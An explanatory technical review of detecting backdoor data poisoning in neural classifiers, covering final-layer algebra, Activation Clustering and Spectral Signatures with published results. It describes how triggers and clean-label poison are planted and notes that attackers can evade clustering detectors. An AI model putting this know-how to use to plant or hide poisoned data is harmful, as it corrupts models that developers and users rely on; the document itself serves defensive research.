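# Detecting poisoned data from a classifier's latent representations and final linear layer

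## How a classifier divides into features and a final linear layer, and what poisoning changes

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known case with road signs. An attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training set and labels them as speed limits. The resulting classifier still recognises ordinary stop signs, so a test on ordinary images shows nothing wrong, but it classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

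The learned rule is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The backdoor makes the classifier label stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, so stop signs are the source class and speed limits are the target class. A poisoned example is any training example that the attacker altered or inserted.

Since 2018, researchers have tried to find poisoned examples by examining the numbers that a trained network computes from each image just before its last step. They expect these numbers to differ between a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign, because the network gives both the same label for different reasons. Simple algebra about the network's last layer shows why this method can work but is not guaranteed to.

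### The two parts of a classifier

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In most image classifiers the last layer is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. All the layers before it make up the feature extractor. For an input x the feature extractor gives a vector h(x), the latent representation of x. Other names for h(x) are the features or activations of x. The final linear layer then computes one score per class:

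z = Wh(x) + b

The matrix W has one row of weights, w_c, for each class c, and the vector b has one number, b_c, for each class. The score z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c is the logit of class c, where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". The network predicts the class with the largest logit:

predicted class = argmax over c of (w_c · h(x) + b_c)

The network converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

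Many of the experiments in this field use ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. It ends with a pooling step that averages each channel over the whole image, followed by a single linear layer, as described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). There are 512 channels, so h(x) has 512 numbers. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) writes the last step of the same network as a weight matrix with C rows and 512 columns, for C classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the last step therefore maps 512 numbers to ten, and W holds 5,120 weights.

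Some networks do not divide neatly into a feature extractor and one final linear layer. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) notes that the part after the feature extractor can contain several linear layers with nonlinear steps between them, and that the small network SqueezeNet uses a convolution there instead. With several linear layers, the algebra below applies to the last one, and h(x) is its input vector.

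### How far the features must move

Suppose the network assigns a clean image x to the source class s, but predicts the target class t when the trigger is added. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) writes the features of the triggered image as h(x) + δ, where δ is the shift that the trigger causes. Any triggered image can be written this way, because δ is just the difference between its features and those of the clean image. The formula involves an assumption only if δ is taken to be about the same for every image.

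Before the shift, the source class leads by a logit gap g = z_s − z_t. For the target class to draw level, the shift must satisfy

w_t · (h(x) + δ) + b_t ≥ w_s · (h(x) + δ) + b_s

which rearranges to

(w_t − w_s) · δ ≥ g

The dot product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of v, this gives

‖δ‖ ≥ g / ‖w_t − w_s‖

So the features must move by at least the logit gap divided by the length of w_t − w_s, the difference between the two weight vectors. This minimum is the distance from h(x) to the plane in feature space where the two logits are equal. The shortest shift that reaches the plane points along w_t − w_s.

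Liu and Qin (2023) prove the same formula in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, where they use it to recognise inputs that belong to none of the training classes. They also explain that it is only a lower bound because the features land in class t only when t scores higher than every other class, not just s, and that may take a longer shift. The formula is exact for the nearest class. In their tests, its relative error was below 1.5%.

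A trigger has to work on many images, which is harder than working on one. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest single shift δ that would move every image in a clean reference set into class k. Leaving out the biases, they require (w_k − w_j) · (δ + h(x_i)) ≥ 0 for each image i and each rival class j. For a given rival, only the image furthest on the wrong side of the boundary matters, because a shift that carries it across also carries the rest.

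*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) measured the final-layer weight vectors and biases in several trained networks. The biases tended to be small, and the weight vectors had similar lengths and roughly evenly spread directions, although with many classes the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, were slightly closer together. If the spread were perfectly even, ‖w_t − w_s‖ would be the same for every pair of classes, and the minimum shift would depend only on the logit gap.

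The bound compares the same image with and without the trigger. It does not give the distance between the poisoned examples and the clean examples of the target class, which a detector needs. The trigger could shift an image's representation a long way and still leave it among those clean examples.

### What the logits leave out

A shift δ has no effect on the logits if Wδ = 0, because then W(h(x) + δ) + b = Wh(x) + b, whatever the length of δ. The vectors with this property make up the null space of W, which is large whenever there are more features than classes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it contains at least 502 of the 512 independent directions. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of ResNet-50 on a thousand classes, with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits. They add a further direction along which every logit rises by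 the same amount, leaving the softmax probabilities unchanged.

For example, a network with three features and two classes might have final-layer weight vectors w_1 = (1, 0, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1, 0), with both biases zero. An image with features (5, 1, 0) gets logits 5 and 1, and softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 98%. An image with features (5, 1, 6) gets the same logits and probability, even though the two feature vectors are 6 apart. A method that uses only the output therefore cannot tell these images apart, but one that measures distances between feature vectors can.

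An image with features (1, 4, 0) has logits 1 and 4, so the classifier assigns it to class 2. The gap to class 1 is 3, and the difference w_1 − w_2 is (1, −1, 0), which has length √2. Moving the image to class 1 therefore takes a shift of at least 3 / √2, or about 2.12. The shortest shift is (1.5, −1.5, 0), which ends at (2.5, 2.5, 0), where the classes tie.

A working backdoor will usually push an image well past the tie, because training rewards confident predictions. One trigger might add (4, −3, 6) to the features, moving the image to (5, 1, 6), well away from clean class-1 images around (5, 1, 0). Another might add (4, −3, 0), moving it to (5, 1, 0) itself. Both backdoors work equally well, but a detector that uses h(x) can find only the first, because the second gives the poisoned image the same features as a clean one. The last layer permits both outcomes, so which of them occurs in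 real networks is an empirical question, and the attacker has some influence over the outcome.

Zöngür and colleagues found that features vary strongly along directions that the final layer does not use. They attribute this to the training loss not depending on these directions, so training does not directly shape the features along them, which stay much like those of a randomly initialised network. Training still affects them indirectly, since the same earlier layers produce every feature. *ViM* (2022) likewise describes information in feature space that cannot be recovered from the logits.

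### Covariance and the principal direction

With 512 features, there is no obvious coordinate to check, so a detector needs a way to pick out the directions worth examining. Detectors usually use the covariance matrix for this.

Take the feature vectors h_1, …, h_n of all training examples that carry a given label, and let μ be their average. The covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ

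For ResNet-18, the covariance matrix of the features has 512 rows and 512 columns. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature, which is its average squared distance from its mean. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two features tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

The matrix also gives the variance in any direction. If v is a vector of length 1, then v · h_i is the position of example i along v, and the variance of these positions is vᵀΣv. The principal direction is the v that makes this variance largest. It is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. For a cloud of points shaped like a rugby ball, the principal direction is the long axis. Further principal directions follow in order of decreasing variance, each at right angles to those before it. Often a few of them account for nearly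 all the variation. Deshagouni and colleagues reduced malware images of 50,176 pixels to 256 principal directions and kept more than 95% of the variance.

Suppose the network with three features has 100 training examples labeled class 1. Ninety are clean and scatter around (5, 1, 0), while ten are poisoned and scatter around (5, 1, 6). Within each group, every feature has a variance of 1. Across all 100 examples, the variance of the third feature is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24, while the other two stay at 1. The principal direction is therefore (0, 0, 1), and the poisoned examples lie at one end of it. If only one of the 100 examples were poisoned, the third feature's variance would be only about 1.36. If the clean examples also had a variance of 1.5 in their first feature, the principal direction would be (1, 0, 0), and the poisoned example would not stand out along it.

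A direction has no effect on the logits if it lies in the null space of W, regardless of how much the data vary along it. Zöngür and colleagues stress that no theory links low variance to the null space, and their measurements indicate that training does not align them either. In the example just given, the direction with the most variance has no effect on the output.

### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), divides poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability attacks make a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually expose them. Backdoor attacks and attacks on a few chosen inputs leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so they require special detectors. Few real attacks have been documented, and NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice. One of its examples is an incident at the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, where someone submitted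 many similar samples of a ransomware family and caused the family to be misclassified.

The simplest backdoor uses mislabelled triggered images, as with the stop signs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the altered image as (1 − m) · x + m · p, where x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. A mask equal to 1 on a few pixels and 0 elsewhere produces a sticker, and a small value everywhere produces a faint overlay. Tang and colleagues installed such a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier with only 200 triggered images, all from one source class, which made up 0.5% of the training images. The model then classified 99.6% of triggered images from that class as the target class, along with more than half of the triggered images from all classes combined.

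In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and a person can't spot the poison by looking for wrong labels. The network can already predict the label from the image's own content, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. Some attacks therefore also distort the image to weaken its natural features. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they suit an attacker who controls the content and not the labelling. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file, and antivirus software then labels it.

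Clean-label poison also changes which images the bound on the shift covers. A poisoned training image starts on the target side of the plane, so the bound implies no minimum displacement for it. The minimum shift applies to a triggered image from another class, which crosses the plane when someone shows it to the trained model.

A third kind of poison has no trigger and aims at a single test image. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) test three such methods in *SAGE*. Feature collision adjusts correctly labelled training images until their features nearly match those of the chosen test image. Bullseye polytope surrounds the test image's features with those of the poison. Gradient matching makes the training updates from the poison resemble the updates that would produce the desired mistake. The test image is unchanged, but training on the poison moves the decision boundary around it. With 500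 poisoned images among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 and no defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and gradient matching in 75–100%, but feature collision succeeded in only 15–35%.

### What the defender has to work with

In the usual setting, the defender has the whole training set and a model trained on it, which may already have learned the backdoor. The defender can compute h(x) for every example, but does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions and also lets the defender choose the network and how to train it.

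Researchers differ most in how many verified examples they assume the defender has. Chen and colleagues assume none. Tang and colleagues assume a clean set between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, and Yang and colleagues use 30 clean images per class. Han and colleagues use 22 verified images for CIFAR-10, two of them known to be poisoned. Iwahana and colleagues assume the defender has a finished model of uncertain origin and a clean reference set of 5% of the training data, but no access to the poisoned examples.

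These numbers understate how hard it is to obtain verified examples. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that human inspectors were good at spotting changed labels but barely better than chance at spotting clean-label poison. Han and colleagues cite that work's finding that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poison. A small error in the verified set can also sharply reduce detection. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relied on 100 verified images and caught 99.95% of the poison. When one of those images was poisoned, it caught only 3.11%.

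### Measuring success

Two of the standard measures describe the detector. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. The other two describe the model, often after the defender has removed the flagged examples and retrained. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Han and colleagues, for instance, compute it on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside that class. For an attack on a single test image, which has no trigger, they use the share of repeated trials in which the attack succeeds. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly.

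Poisoned examples are rare, so most flagged examples can be clean even when the false positive rate is low. Yang and colleagues report average true positive rates above 99.5% and average false positive rates below 2%. Suppose a detector has rates of exactly 99.5% and 2%, and CIFAR-10 contains 500 poisoned images. The detector removes about 498 of them along with 990 clean images, which make up two thirds of everything it removes. That may be acceptable, since only 2% of the clean data is lost.

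False positive rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Han and colleagues calculate theirs as the share of removed images that were clean, which was 50.8% in one experiment. The wrongly removed images made up about 1% of all clean images.

A defence should be judged by how many images it removes as well as by how far it lowers attack success. Against one gradient-matching attack, Han and colleagues' method and an older one, EPIC, both cut the success rate to 5%, but Han and colleagues' method removed 897 images on average, while EPIC removed 20,174, about 40% of the training set. A defence does not always need to find all the poison. On the larger dataset Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues removed only about half of it, and attack success still fell from 30% to 10%.

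Detection rates also depend on which attacks researchers include. Yang and colleagues limited their main comparison to attacks with a success rate above 80%, and on two of their three datasets this excluded three of the four clean-label attacks. Their averages therefore cover only successful attacks, and represent clean-label poison less fully than mislabelled poison.

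## 2017–2018: Clustering the last hidden layer

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted the stop-sign backdoor described above and examined the insides of the networks they had attacked. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used either one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner as the trigger. In one version of the attack, they labelled each triggered digit as the next digit up. The trained network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered test digits in this way, but its error on clean digits was only 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an untampered network. Some filters in its first layer appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger.

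A traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons.

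These neurons seem to carry the backdoor, since amplifying them made the attack stronger. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 and then retrained the network's later layers on Swedish signs. Compared with retraining without the multiplication, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports similar trigger-only neurons in networks for face and speech recognition.

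A defender could not repeat this comparison, because Gu and colleagues averaged activations over images already sorted into clean and triggered sets. The layer they examined also comes two layers before the last hidden layer, which outputs h(x). Their finding therefore suggests, but does not establish, that triggered images differ from clean ones in h(x).

### Activation Clustering step by step

In November 2018, Chen and colleagues published a detector that needs no sorted sets. Their method, Activation Clustering, works as follows:

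1. Train the network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record h(x), the output of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these vectors by class.
4. Within each class, reduce every vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis.
5. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means.
6. Test whether either cluster is poison.

Chen and colleagues also tried using more layers, but on MNIST, detection was better with the last hidden layer alone. They suggest that early layers respond to simple visual features that have little to do with poison and add noise. They describe step 3 as grouping the data by label, but their pseudocode groups it by the network's prediction. The difference is small if the network has learned its training labels, because it then predicts the target class for poisoned examples too.

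The method reduces the activations to 10 numbers because distances between points become more alike, and so less informative, as the number of dimensions grows. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the data's positions are as statistically independent of each other as possible. In practice, it usually rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, then finds the directions where the distribution of positions looks least like a bell curve. Positions along a direction that separates two groups can form two humps, so ICA may pick out that direction even if the variance along it is modest. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead keeps the directions of greatest variance. Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective, and got roughly equal results with 6, 10 and 14 components. Spectral Signatures, another detector from the same month, skips clustering and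 ranks examples by their position along the principal direction.

Many later tests of Activation Clustering have used PCA instead, as does the version documented in BackdoorBench, a software collection for comparing attacks and defences. Poor results from such tests may therefore not apply exactly to the original method.

The k-means algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance from the points to their centres, or leaves it the same. Dividing n points into clusters of n₁ and n₂ points, with means a distance d apart, lowers that total by

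(n₁ n₂ / n) × d²

compared with keeping them as one cluster.

This formula shows why the amount of poison matters. In the earlier three-feature example, a class has 90 clean examples around (5, 1, 0) and ten poisoned ones around (5, 1, 6), with a variance of 1 within each group. Separating the two groups lowers the total by (90 × 10 / 100) × 6² = 324. Cutting the class in half along the first feature lowers it by only about 64, because the means of two halves of a bell curve are about 1.6 apart, so k-means separates the poison. If there is only one poisoned example at the same distance, isolating it lowers the total by about 36, which is less than 64, so k-means splits the clean examples.

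### How closely the clusters matched the poison

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, traffic signs from the LISA dataset and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. To poison an MNIST image, they inverted a pattern of pixels in its corner and labelled the image as the next digit. With 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. The F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poison, was 99.96%.

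These figures do not quite fit a poison share of 10%. For the digit 0, for example, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.89% and an F1 score of 99.83%. With 10% poison, that accuracy would imply an F1 score of about 99.45%. The published F1 score fits a poison share of about a third. The discrepancy matters little because they report nearly identical results with 15% and 33% poison.

They also clustered the raw pixels of the MNIST images in the same way to check whether the network was needed. With 10% poison, this gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%, while flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of 90%. The network's features therefore separated the poison far better than the raw pixels did. With 33% poison, though, clustering raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%, so at that share the task is fairly easy even without a network.

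The LISA experiment used small images of signs in five broad classes, with a picture of a sticky note as the trigger. Detection was perfect with 15% and 33% of the target class poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor at 10% or less, so they could not test detection at those rates. For the reviews, they added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Detection was again perfect, with poison making up 10% of the negative class.

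K-means might also separate natural groups within a class instead of separating out the poison. Chen and colleagues tested this on two varied classes, each poisoned from more than one source class. They first merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. Detection accuracy was 99.9% and the F1 score was 99.68%. They also poisoned the warning signs, which include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, with both stop signs and speed limits, and detection was perfect.

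### Deciding which cluster is poison

Because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for whether one of them is poison.

The most reliable method was exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. Let l be the number of examples that receive their original label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. If l / p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poison and takes the most common other label as the poison's source class. For example, if a suspect cluster labelled as speed limits contains stop signs with stickers, a network trained without any stickered signs should classify most of them as stop signs.

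Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation because it needs no further training. Clean classes tend to split into two clusters of roughly equal size, while poisoned data forms a smaller cluster. The defender sets an upper limit on the fraction of a class that could be poisoned and flags any cluster that makes up less than that fraction.

The third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to members of the other cluster. Its score is

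s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An example's silhouette score is close to 1 if it lies deep inside a well-separated cluster, around 0 if it lies on the border, and negative if it is nearer to the other cluster. A high average score over the class suggests that the class contains two distinct groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison.

Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, with and without poison. The poison share was 15% for the digits and speed limits, 30% for the warning signs and about 10% for the negative reviews.

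| Class | Smaller cluster, with poison | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, with poison | Silhouette, clean | l / p, with poison | l / p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
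| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Digits 7–9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Exclusionary reclassification clearly separated poisoned from clean clusters, with ratios of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. However, it relies on the poison being mislabeled. A new network would probably give clean-label poison the label it already has, so the poison would pass as clean.

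Cluster size gave a much narrower margin. The smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning-sign class and 30% of each of two clean classes. A limit set low enough to spare all clean classes can also miss an attack that uses more poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested a PCA version of the method on CIFAR-10, using features from just before the final pooling step. This version flagged a cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. It caught 91.6% of the poison when the attack altered 1% of the training set, and 96.0% at 5%. At 10% it flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images.

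The likely reason is that the limit applies to the target class, not the whole dataset. Poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set adds 5,000 relabelled images to a class of 5,000, so half of the enlarged class is poison. At 5%, poison makes up a third of the class, just under Tamang's limit. The k-means clusters may still have matched the poison at 10%, but Tamang did not check this. The method also wrongly flagged about 3% of all images in two of five runs on clean data.

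The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped. Two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, while clean classes scored up to 0.11. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no clean data to calibrate with, but acknowledge that it may not be fully accurate. They write that a class consistently scored higher with poison than without, but the warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison. K-means still clustered those signs perfectly, so a low score does not mean that it failed to find the poison.

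The threshold also varies between networks. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) looked for the value that detected the most attacks on CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. It was 0.52 for a network with 512 filters in its last layers and 0.29 for one with 64. They could tune it only because they knew which training sets contained poison.

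A person can also inspect the clusters. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in each cluster and made mosaics of them. One mosaic of images labeled as speed limits clearly showed stop signs with sticky notes. For the reviews, they extracted the typical words of each cluster, one with 4,798 reviews and the other with 479. The smaller cluster's main words included the attacker's signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

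### Repairing the network

After finding the poison, a defender can remove it and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, relabelling the poisoned examples with their source class and continuing to train the existing network on them. On MNIST this took 14 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each of the 14 epochs was also much shorter because it covered only the relabelled examples instead of the full dataset.

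Before the repair, the network misclassified 31–35% of a test set that mixed clean and triggered digits. Afterwards, the error was at most 1.6% for any digit. The repair depends on knowing the source class, which exclusionary reclassification normally identifies. But for the speed limits, the new network assigned only 45% of the excluded poison to the stop-sign class. Relabelling the whole cluster as stop signs would still have been correct, because all the poison came from that class. If poison comes from several classes, a single new label will be wrong for some of it.

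### Why the poison separates

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that poisoned images still look mostly like their source class. A backdoored network must continue to tell clean source images from clean target images, so it needs features that differ between the two classes. A stop sign with a sticker should keep many of its stop-sign features and therefore differ from real speed-limit signs. By contrast, training doesn't require the network to distinguish images within a class, such as 7s and 8s that share a label.

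They support this with a plot of the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, its poison, and clean 4s, 5s and 6s. As the explanation predicts, the poison lies close to the clean images from its source classes, and the 7s, 8s and 9s are much less separated from one another. But the plot covers only one network and three principal directions, and points that are close in those directions can be far apart in others.

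The trigger-only neurons in *BadNets* suggest a different cause. A triggered image's features are h(x) + δ. The source-class explanation concerns h(x), while the trigger-only neurons contribute to the shift δ. Either part could separate the poison from the clean target images. Chen and colleagues describe the poison in their plot as clustered together, although it came from three different digits. A shared δ would help explain that, so the plot does not rule out a contribution from the trigger.

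Exclusionary reclassification also does not show that the backdoored network represented source-class content in its last hidden layer. When a new network assigns the poisoned images to their source class, this shows only that the images still contain that content.

### Small datasets, plentiful poison and visible triggers

The 2018 experiments used easy conditions. MNIST digits are simple, the traffic signs had only five classes, and there were about 5,300 negative reviews. Poison made up roughly 10% to 33% of each target class, and every trigger was a fixed, conspicuous pattern. The perfect results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects rarer or subtler poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means can separate poison perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible, but does worse with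 subtle triggers. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also links the method's success to explicit triggers.

Xiang and colleagues tested fainter triggers, such as changes of at most 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255 across the whole image, or changes to a few pixels. They made 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 to 600 poisoned images, or about a tenth of the target class. To test only the clustering, they gave the method the target class. On the wider of two networks, it found 79–99% of the poison, and in 14 of the 18 attacks it removed less than 0.5% of the clean images in that class. On the narrower network, it found 23–96% of the poison, and in 16 attacks it removed more than 20% of the clean images.

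The attacks worked on both networks, with success rates above 86%. Faint triggers alone therefore did not defeat clustering, and the choice of network made a large difference. The defender chooses the network but cannot know beforehand which one will separate the poison.

None of these attacks was designed to evade clustering. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade it by changing the data alone. The poison would have to resemble the target class in feature space regardless of the network and training settings the defender chose. An attacker could compute small changes to each image to achieve this, but the backdoor might not work on new images. If the attacker also had to compute such changes at test time, a sticker would no longer be enough to trigger the backdoor.

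IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, the 2018 announcement of software that includes the method, was more cautious. It warned that adversaries can bypass defences they know about. Later attacks confirmed this by keeping poisoned data from forming a separate cluster. The software still offers Activation Clustering, but its documentation, *art.defences.detector.poison*, now refers users to a 2019 paper on the method's limitations.

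## 2018: Finding poison in the directions of greatest variance

Activation Clustering splits each class in two and then needs another test to decide whether either part is poison. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead gives every training example a score and discards the highest-scoring ones. The score depends only on the principal direction of the example's class in feature space. "Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the "signature" is the detectable change that poison makes to them.

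### The algorithm

Besides the data, the defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method then works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the untrusted data.
2. For each class, run every example with that label through the network and record its vector R(x_i) at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the class average R̂ from each vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
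4. Find the top right singular vector v of M.
5. Give each example the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from the class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. After treating every class this way, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The top right singular vector v is the same as the principal direction. The length of Mv is the top singular value s, and s²/n is the variance of the n examples along v. Squaring the score in step 5 matters because −v is also a top right singular vector, so the poison may lie at either end of this direction.

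In the earlier three-feature example, the principal direction is the third feature, where the 90 clean examples centre on 0 and the ten poisoned ones on 6. The class average is 0.6, so a typical clean example scores 0.6² = 0.36 and a typical poisoned one scores 5.4², or about 29. If the defender assumes ten poisoned examples, the method removes 15 examples, most likely all ten poisoned ones and five clean ones.

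### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the scores separate poison from clean data. They treat a class as a mixture of two groups, a fraction 1 − ε of clean examples and a fraction ε of poisoned ones, whose means differ by Δ. The groups are "ε-spectrally separable" if there is a cut-off t such that, along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than t from the mean of the whole class, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie closer to it than t.

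The lemma supposes that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups are then separable if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

With 5% poison, the means must be √120 σ apart, or about 11σ. With 1% poison, they must be √600 σ apart, or about 24.5σ. Since σ² must bound the variance in every direction, the required distance depends on the direction in which the examples vary most, even if the poison differs from the clean data along a direction in which they hardly vary. Later detectors rescale the features to remove this dependence.

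The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixture:

Σ_mix = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the spread within the groups, and together they contribute at most σ² in any direction. The third comes from the gap between the means. It adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining them and nothing at right angles to it. The principal direction has at least as much variance as that line, so

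ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ vᵀΣ_mix v ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)²

If σ² is small compared with ε‖Δ‖², v must point roughly along Δ. Under the lemma's condition, (v · Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so v is within about 35 degrees of the line between the means.

The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. For a distribution of any shape, at most a share σ²/r² lies further than r from the mean. Taking r = σ/√ε makes this share at most ε. With 5% poison, at least 95% of each group lies within 4.5σ of its own mean. The two means are at least 9.9σ apart along v, so a cut-off just fits between these two ranges.

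The guarantee is weaker than the word "separable" suggests. Clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones, so a fraction ε of the clean examples can be almost as numerous as all the poisoned ones. If those clean examples had the highest scores, removing 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned would catch only about half the poison. The method should usually do much better on real data, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. In a normal distribution, fewer than one example in 100,000 lies more than 4.5σ from the mean.

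The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the three-feature example, σ is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the lemma requires a distance of at least √60, or about 7.7. The groups are only 6 apart, but the scores still separate them.

### Removing poison from CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer residual network. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random, such as aeroplanes labelled as birds and ships labelled as frogs. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random position and colour. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, which they call 5% and 10%.

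The networks kept their usual accuracy of 92–93% on clean test images. With 250 poisoned images, most of the backdoors worked on about 90% of triggered test images or more. The main results were:

| Target class | Attack success, 250 poisoned | Missed, of 250 | Attack success after retraining | Rate for a clean network | Missed, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 7 |
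| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Cat | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Bird | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

The column for a clean network gives the share of triggered images that a network without a backdoor misclassifies as the target class. Retraining reduced attack success to about that level in every row, including the first, where 57 poisoned images stayed in the data, evidently too few to plant the backdoor again.

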